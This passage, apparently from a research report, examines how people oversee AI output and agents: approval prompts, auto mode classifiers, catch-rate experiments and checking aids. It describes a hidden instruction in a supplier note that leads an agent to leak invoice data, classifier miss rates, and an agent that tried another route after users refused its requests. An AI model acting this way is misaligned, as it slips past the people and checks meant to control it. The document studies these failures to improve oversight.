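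More direct evidence comes from patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on promotions that reduce the time examiners have for each application. After such a promotion, examiners search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. The extra time they had before promotion was useful because there were further documents to search and they knew what they were looking for.

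Extra time helped less in Dell'Acqua's experiment, where recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI took about 60% longer than those with the 85%-accurate AI but made about as many correct decisions. Once they had read the few facts they had about each applicant, they could only think about the same facts for longer. People can also spend less time checking without becoming less accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

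Lijo's model assumes that a checker who keeps looking will eventually find any fault. A small change allows for faults that she wouldn't recognise however long she looked:

share of faults found = a × (1 − exp(−V/k))

Here V is the time she spends checking, k is the average time she takes to find a fault she can recognise, and a is the share of faults she can recognise. If k is 5 minutes and a is 60%, she finds 52% of faults in ten minutes and 59% in twenty. A colleague who can recognise 90% of faults finds 78% in ten minutes. Doubling her time adds 7 percentage points, while having the colleague check instead adds 26.

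This fits the coding experiment, where many participants checked for the wrong thing. Another five minutes of general checks would probably have helped little. How people spend the time also matters. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time in tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. Software that measures effort by counting keystrokes would have given the better checkers a lower score.

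None of these experiments randomly varied the stakes or the reward for accuracy. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that serious ones would prompt more checking. People at work may therefore check more carefully than people in an experiment. But they also have deadlines, encounter fewer errors and don't expect a researcher to have planted any, all of which would make them catch a smaller share of them.

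### What 106 experiments can't settle

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call this meta-analysis the largest of its kind and conclude from such experiments that simply combining a person with an AI often produces worse results than the better of the two would alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for example, were right about 74% of the time with an AI that was right 85% of the time.

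An average over these experiments is a poor guide to any particular office because the effect of combining people with AI differed greatly between experiments. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results is not due to chance, was 97.7%. Most of the experiments also predate today's language models. They used simpler systems that sort cases into categories, and checking whether a category is right is a different job from checking a forty-page report.

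Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure of oversight. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and one of its 50 errors is catastrophic. A human overseer corrects 10 errors, including the catastrophic one, but overturns 20 correct decisions. She lowers accuracy from 95% to 94%. But if an ordinary error takes an hour to fix and the catastrophic one takes 100, she cuts the time spent fixing errors from 149 hours to 60. She therefore saves time overall if she spends less than 89 hours reviewing the cases.

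The comparison with "the better of the two" also assumes that someone knows which is better. An organisation may be able to find out only by having people check the AI's work.

### Rules that require a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Naito summarises it, these people must be able to monitor how the system operates and to detect and deal with anomalies. The requirement has not yet taken effect. Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

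Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these policies can give false assurance. Because an official will check the results, a government may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have considered too risky. If the official misses most of the errors, the policy has made people less safe. The official may also get the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

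The experiments support much of this criticism. Most participants who missed a silent defect had checked the code and were confident in it, and very experienced radiologists followed more than half of the wrong suggestions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people anchored on an algorithm's score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities.

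But oversight had some value in the same experiments. Advanced programmers caught more than half of the silent defects, and doctors removed most of the serious errors from their notes. A rule could therefore require the conditions under which people catch errors, rather than only requiring a person to be present. It could set a minimum time per case, require overseers to show that they can do the task without the AI, and require organisations to measure how many errors overseers catch.

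A minimum time is the easiest of these to enforce but achieves the least by itself, because it doesn't guarantee attention. It also requires more reviewers as AI produces more work. Naito calculates that if the amount of reviewing grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays when they fall behind by only 2.6 years. A regulator that sets a minimum time would eventually have to let organisations review fewer cases or make them limit how many the AI handles.

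Measuring detection addresses Green's criticism more directly. If an overseer catches every one of n planted errors, an inspector can be 95% confident that her true catch rate is above r when

rⁿ ≤ 0.05

A checker who catches all 14 planted errors in a test has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate above 80%. Showing a rate above 90% takes 29 planted errors, all caught. If the checker misses any, the test needs more errors to show the same rate. Whoever runs the test would also have to count false alarms, or a checker could pass by rejecting everything.

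People miss more errors when errors are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect, so a test with many planted errors can overstate how well a checker usually performs. A checker who knows she is being tested, and that a fifth of the cases contain errors, will be much more suspicious than on an ordinary day, when one case in a thousand does. To measure her usual performance, the experimenter would have to spread the planted errors thinly over several months of ordinary work, without telling her when to expect them.

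## How people approve and interrupt AI agents

Supervising an AI agent differs from reviewing a finished draft because the agent may delete files, send messages or change settings on a shared server before it reports that it is done. Some actions never appear in the result. A developer can read every line of code an agent wrote and still not learn that it opened a file of passwords.

### Where a person can step in

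The person supervising an agent can approve each action, approve a plan before the agent starts, watch it work and interrupt, or look only at the result. Many people combine these. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, which allowed several answers, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits in advance (such as folders the agent may not touch), and 40.2% let agents run with little monitoring.

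Requiring approval for every action can fail even when the user reads each request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks normal because the user has already approved both the tool and the recipient. To notice the problem, she would have to remember what went into the file several steps earlier.

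A plan shows the whole job better than a single step does, and approving it can replace approving each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. But the user approves the plan before the agent has run into anything unexpected. A user who watches the agent work can catch a mistake, but may be too slow to stop a deletion, which can take less than a second. Checking only the result takes no attention during the work, but it happens too late to stop an action that can't be undone.

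### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on usage records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It covers people who signed up after September 2025, when the product asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

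More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise agents. New users check actions beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Under this interpretation, a user who no longer reads fifty routine requests can pay more attention to where the work is heading. A more pessimistic interpretation is that people tire of the prompts, turn them off, and interrupt when they happen to notice a problem.

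The rise in interruptions seems to favour the first reading, but it could have other causes. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but with auto-approve on, she has to interrupt the agent. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they auto-approve, and all sessions have the same number of turns. If the share of auto-approve sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though nobody has become more attentive. A gap as wide as the one between 1% and 21% seems unlikely, so the shift to auto-approve probably explains only part of the rise.

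Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the growth in auto-approval may just be users changing a default setting they never liked. The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months between September and February averaged about five a day.

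Users interrupt agents mostly to steer them. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

Choosing between these readings requires knowing how often the agent did something that deserved an interruption. Nine interruptions per hundred turns would be excellent if ten turns needed one, but poor if forty did. Fewer interruptions aren't necessarily a bad sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

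Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions save users from watching for every ambiguity, but they don't help when the agent is confident and wrong, because it then has no reason to ask.

### Approving 97% of prompts

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's engineers had reported a rate of 93% in March. Anthropic suggests that a rate this high means many users click through by reflex.

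They may, but the approval rate alone can't establish it, because most requests are probably safe. Here are two invented reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safe requests refused | 20 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| All requests approved | 97% | 97% |

The same problem arose with the hospital radiologists who came to reject fewer of the AI's alerts.

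The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 agent users, 13 said they choose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

Users treat plans very differently. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't simply approve everything they are shown. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign of closer scrutiny. That is likely, since there are far fewer plans to read and a plan is written in terms of what the user wants. But a user may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, not because she found a fault, so neither the 39% nor the 97% measures how often users catch faults.

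### One dangerous command

Anthropic's stronger evidence of inattention comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block an action.

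The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The published overlaps are enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having such a tester review the commands the classifier allowed would hardly help. Testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands (5%), so the two together would stop 89.6% instead of 89.0%. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier caught, and this higher rate suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise.

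Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been working faster or approving more freely from the start. Showing each person several dangerous commands would test the decline better, though people who noticed the first would be on guard for the next.

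The setting probably lowered the catch rate. Testers had no files of their own to lose, and anyone who assumed a research vendor would not let them break anything had little reason to refuse. The prompt also competed with a coding task for their attention. But the commands were clearly dangerous, while real ones can be ambiguous. I would not take 13.6% as the catch rate for developers working on their own company's servers, but even if their rate were several times higher, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

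People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. But well over a third of all actions were unrequested, compared with one command in a whole session in Anthropic's test. The prompts also explained each action in plain language, and participants had nothing else to do. They may have welcomed some of the unrequested actions they approved, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so the remaining 40% may not all have been oversights.

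### Replacing prompts with a classifier

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Unlike full auto-approve, auto mode has a classifier review actions in the user's place. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Because new users now start without approving each action, the share of users who work this way will be a weaker measure of how many chose to.

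Anthropic's March engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project folder without review. A classifier reviews other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

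Adding the second stage reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In March, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones taken from real sessions. With both stages, the system blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user, for example because a vague request to tidy something up seemed to cover a deletion.

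Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, partly with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that tested it with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and they may prefer manual approval when working on live systems, where an error does more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and a model did the grading.

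The company sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It says that auto mode lets the agent run longer and that business users who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. Keen developers may have been the first to adopt it, so auto mode may not have caused all of that increase. Somebody still has to review the additional pull requests, as at He and colleagues' company.

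In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he is concerned that the classifier still lets through 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

How much the 11% matters depends on how well people review commands without auto mode. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before it did more harm than one supervised by such testers. That margin is large even if people give agents longer and riskier jobs once the prompts are gone. But a developer who reads each request closely and refuses 95% of the dangerous ones would be worse off relying on the classifier. Anthropic agrees, and still recommends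 that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page, file or other material it reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of 720 attacks succeeded in auto mode. The result is weaker evidence for auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without that protection, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. The 720 attacks consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind.

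Willison says a classifier might miss, for example, a harmful step that outside software's instructions present as routine preparation. He would rather limit which data and tools an agent can reach, so that a wrong decision does little damage. These limits take time to set up, but unlike approval prompts, they don't depend on anyone's attention when the agent acts.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

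In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) found that those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. This is evidence against the favourable reading of Anthropic's usage data, in which experienced users move their attention to where it matters and so should look harder at the requests they still receive. The evidence is modest because the developers reported their own habits and may watch the agent in ways the questions didn't cover.

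Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully weren't clearly more careful when approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were more careful about some risky actions, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what the agent had done, so most may never recheck an action they approved without reading.

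Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues found that the gap remained after they controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about a danger evidently isn't enough to make people read the approval prompts, although the survey doesn't show why the informed developers read them less.

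In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of those asked about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if dangerous requests look unusual, but the invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' example would not look unusual.

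Deadlines can also reduce how much people review. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver, they would read nothing and ship the code if it worked when tested. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns from past approvals what to allow in future. Such software could turn a week of rushed approvals into permanent permissions that don't reflect the user's considered preferences.

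Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits behind the refusals. Looking for alternatives is useful if the user objected only to one command, but not if they objected to what the agent was trying to do.

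People who use agents have less to do but still have a lot to keep track of. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, while 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both.

### Fewer prompts, or better ones

One way to reduce the load is to let people set rules in advance. In Yan's experiment, a third group chose whether the assistant could always take four kinds of action, such as spending money, could never take them, or had to ask first. This group received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. After counting the time they spent setting rules, they saved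 an average of only 13 seconds, which could be due to chance.

In another group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones. These participants took about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. They may have taken longer only because the model had already approved the easy requests. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than the group that reviewed all 18.

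Approval prompts could also explain more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had auto-approved actions, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear (a few reports involved both). These reports don't establish how risky auto-approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm.

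Hossain and colleagues tested how much additional information helps. Eighty volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests, using one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
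| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display shows the user, for instance, that the file contains full invoice rows and is about to go to the auditor. Its improvement over the plain log could be due to chance. Showing more information at all produced a large gain, but it also doubled the time per decision.

Half the requests in this test were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe, using the last display instead of the first would take about 4.7 more hours per 1,000 requests and prevent 0.31 unsafe approvals, or roughly 15 hours for each unsafe approval prevented. That much time might be worth spending to protect a hospital's records but not a hobby project.

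A classifier could reduce the time people spend on approvals by choosing which requests they see. If it had the same error rates as the quick first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier had in March, a user would see about 86 of the 1,000 requests, and reading them in the fuller display would take about 48 minutes instead of 9 hours. If people caught unsafe requests as often as in the experiment, they would stop about 71% of them. Anthropic's full classifier stopped 83% of a different set of dangerous actions in March without taking any of the user's time. People who see only the suspicious requests would therefore have to judge them better than these volunteers did to improve on the classifier's decisions.

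## Trials of tools that help people check

When Hossain and colleagues gave people more information about an AI agent's requests, people approved fewer unsafe ones but spent twice as long on each request. A tool makes supervision more efficient without making it less accurate only if people catch as many errors in less time, or more errors in the same time. Designers have tried explanations that are quick to check, screens that hold back the AI's answer until the user has thought about the question, and second models that check the first one's work for faults, but each of these also gives the user a new task.

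### Explanations that are quick to check

Most early experiments found that explanations did not make an AI easier to supervise, and in some of them explanations made people accept more wrong answers. Explanations should help, because people can reject an answer when the reasons for it are bad. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations in these experiments had been too much work to check. For instance, checking an AI's calorie guess for each ingredient in a photographed meal takes about as much effort as guessing the meal's calories yourself.

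The researchers tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to work out which of four exits the start led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, seeing the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") for the same route helped no more than giving no explanation, because following them step by step is hard work.

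A made-up example shows why people might behave this way. Suppose a large maze takes 5 minutes to solve, the AI is wrong one time in five, and a wrong answer is as bad as losing 10 minutes.

| What the person does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Accepts the suggestion unchecked | 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes |
| Solves the maze alone | 5 minutes |
| Traces the written directions, and solves the maze if they are wrong | 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 minutes |
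| Follows the drawn route, and solves the maze if it is wrong | 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 minutes |

Accepting the suggestion unchecked takes the least time on average, including time lost to wrong answers, unless the route is drawn, which makes checking faster. If a wrong answer lost a person 30 minutes, accepting unchecked would lose them an average of 6 minutes, and even solving the maze alone would take less time. A small maze takes a few seconds to solve, so people don't need an explanation.

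Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the reward for accuracy, which none of the experiments with planted errors in code or job applications did. They paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. At least some overreliance is therefore a choice about how much effort to make, and an employer can reduce it by raising the reward for accuracy or making checks easier.

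In a small follow-up, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Each of them saw only three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of accepting them could still be around 6%. Mazes are also an unusually favourable case because anyone who looked could see every error, whereas nothing marks a wrong tariff figure in a policy analyst's draft. The experiments measured which suggestions people accepted, so they show that people caught more errors but not how long checking took.

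### What an explanation has to prove

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer may help an engineer debug the AI, but it usually doesn't help the user judge whether the answer is right.

They sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification, and looked at whether people working with the AI did better than either would have done alone:

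| Explanation | Did better than either alone | Did better, but perhaps not because of the explanation | Did not do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the tasks. In two of the studies, for instance, people answered questions about long texts with the help of an AI's arguments. People could question the AI in one study, which succeeded, but not in the other, which failed. Fok and Weld count the arguments as verifiable in the first study and unverifiable in the second. That distinction may be justified, but someone who doesn't know the results should sort the tasks before anyone treats the table as a test of the theory.

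The theory does help explain why similar-looking explanations differ in value. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still can't confirm the answer, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. Similarly, a link from each tariff figure to its row in the official table lets the analyst check the figure, while a paragraph on why the figure is relevant does not.

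Even a good explanation may prove only part of what the user needs to know. In a maze, a suggested route that crosses a wall is wrong, but the suggested exit may still be right. A valid route to one exit doesn't prove that no other exit is closer. Similarly, a user can follow links to sources to confirm what a brief says, but the links won't show that it left out a repealed regulation. Users then have the added task of working out what the explanation leaves unproven.

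Being able to verify answers can also improve accuracy without saving time. If a person is right with probability h alone, the AI is right with probability a, and she can always tell when it is right, then

accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 80% of the time working with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Together they are right 82% of the time. But she has to check every answer and still do 90% of the tasks herself, so she would almost certainly be faster without the AI. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she would reach 98% and redo only a tenth of the tasks.

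### Making people think first

Some doctors use checklists or a deliberate pause, known to researchers as cognitive forcing functions, to keep from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions on 199 online participants. Each question showed a photograph of a meal, and participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

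In one forcing design, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In the last, they waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

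| Design | Correct on all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. On the full task, which also required people to find the best replacement, forcing reduced overreliance only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

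Forcing didn't measurably improve accuracy over all questions. The averages suggest why:

accuracy when the AI was right = (accuracy on all questions − 0.25 × accuracy when it was wrong) / 0.75

This gives about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately and 67% for those in the forcing designs. Forcing therefore seems to have raised accuracy by about 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. If those effects stayed the same with a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about one time in five. The estimate is rough, and an office might accept lower overall accuracy if following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

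Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale) but not more mentally demanding. They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but both differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity mainly because people who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit more from the forcing designs. On the full task, they were the only group to give significantly more correct answers when the AI was wrong.

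Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's is a new task, and it takes time. The experiment didn't compare how long the designs took, but participants averaged about 35 seconds per question over the whole session, so a 30-second wait is a large addition. Answering first is practical for a choice of ingredient or a yes-or-no diagnosis, but an analyst who had to write her own brief before seeing the model's would save no drafting time. She could instead list the three rules she expects the brief to cover, which takes a few minutes and might expose an omission, though the experiment didn't test this.

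### A model that looks for bugs

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on paid contractors' ratings of its answers, so the training can reward errors that the contractors overlook. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, described them, and ranked several critiques of the code. CriticGPT then learned to write critiques that contractors would rank highly.

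CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which lacked CriticGPT's special training, both caught many more planted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attribute their poorer results mainly to shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. On errors that ChatGPT itself had made, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

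Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone, though no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted comments and less often added them, so their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but still more than those of contractors without help. The comparison covers the quality of the reviews, so it doesn't show whether the help saved any of the 50 minutes.

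Reviewers can spend much of their time judging false alarms. McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

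The cost of finding each real problem is

minutes per problem found = minutes to review an answer / share of reviewed answers with a problem

If reviewing an answer takes 10 minutes (an invented figure), finding a problem takes about 42 minutes with the critic and 167 without it. Even with the critic, three quarters of the reviews turn up nothing serious. The comparison may also overstate the critic's benefit, because a persuasive critique can lead a contractor to lower a fair rating. It also doesn't measure how many bad answers the critic missed.

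A critic model that makes more comments catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the model, but they didn't know which setting was best. The best setting depends on the reviewer's time and the harm a bug would do.

CriticGPT is far behind current models, so its catch rates are out of date. The test also used short pieces of code, but today's agents change many files at once, and a bug may depend on how those files interact.

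### AI reviewers and the maintainers' workload

In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, a model that comments on pull requests. A human maintainer still decides whether to merge each request. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who didn't, across about 975,000 pull requests over two years.

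After adopting the AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and each had about 14% more review comments. The AI may have written some of those comments, but maintainers still have to read them. If both increases apply to the same pull requests, they have about 25% more comments to deal with in total.

The increase came from both people and bots, but it followed a different course for each:

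| | Pull requests by people | Pull requests by bots |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in number | +8% | +5% |
| Course over time | Jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group | Rose steadily |
| Lines added per pull request | −14% | +4% |
| Chance of a merge at any given moment, with AI review | 4% higher | 21.5% lower |

Most of the bots followed fixed rules, such as opening a pull request when outside software needs an update, and were not AI agents. AI agents' accounts produced only 1.7% of all pull requests. The researchers also couldn't observe whether the people used AI to write their code. These results therefore don't show how AI review affects the handling of agents' code.

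The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Xu and colleagues compared each group with all pull requests that the AI had not reviewed, regardless of who wrote them. If maintainers are generally slower to merge bots' pull requests, the 21.5% would include that difference as well as any effect of AI review. A fairer test would compare bots' pull requests with and without AI review.

Maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool. Some may have turned it on because they expected a busy month, which would make the tool appear to cause the extra work. But one busy month less easily explains the steady rise in bots' pull requests.

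Pull requests written by people merged slightly faster when AI reviewed them, though the advantage shrank as the changes grew larger. The study measured elapsed time, so it can't show whether maintainers spent fewer minutes reading, and it didn't count the errors they caught. Maintainers would also merge faster if they trusted the AI's verdict and stopped checking the code themselves.

### Faster reviews, but no easier to keep up

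Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others there. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI in their own reviews. Most developers who answered the questions about its effects said it had made their reviews faster (68%, versus 11% slower) and better (78%, versus 4% worse).

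People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't. This doesn't show that AI review made things worse, because overloaded reviewers have more reason to try it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone.

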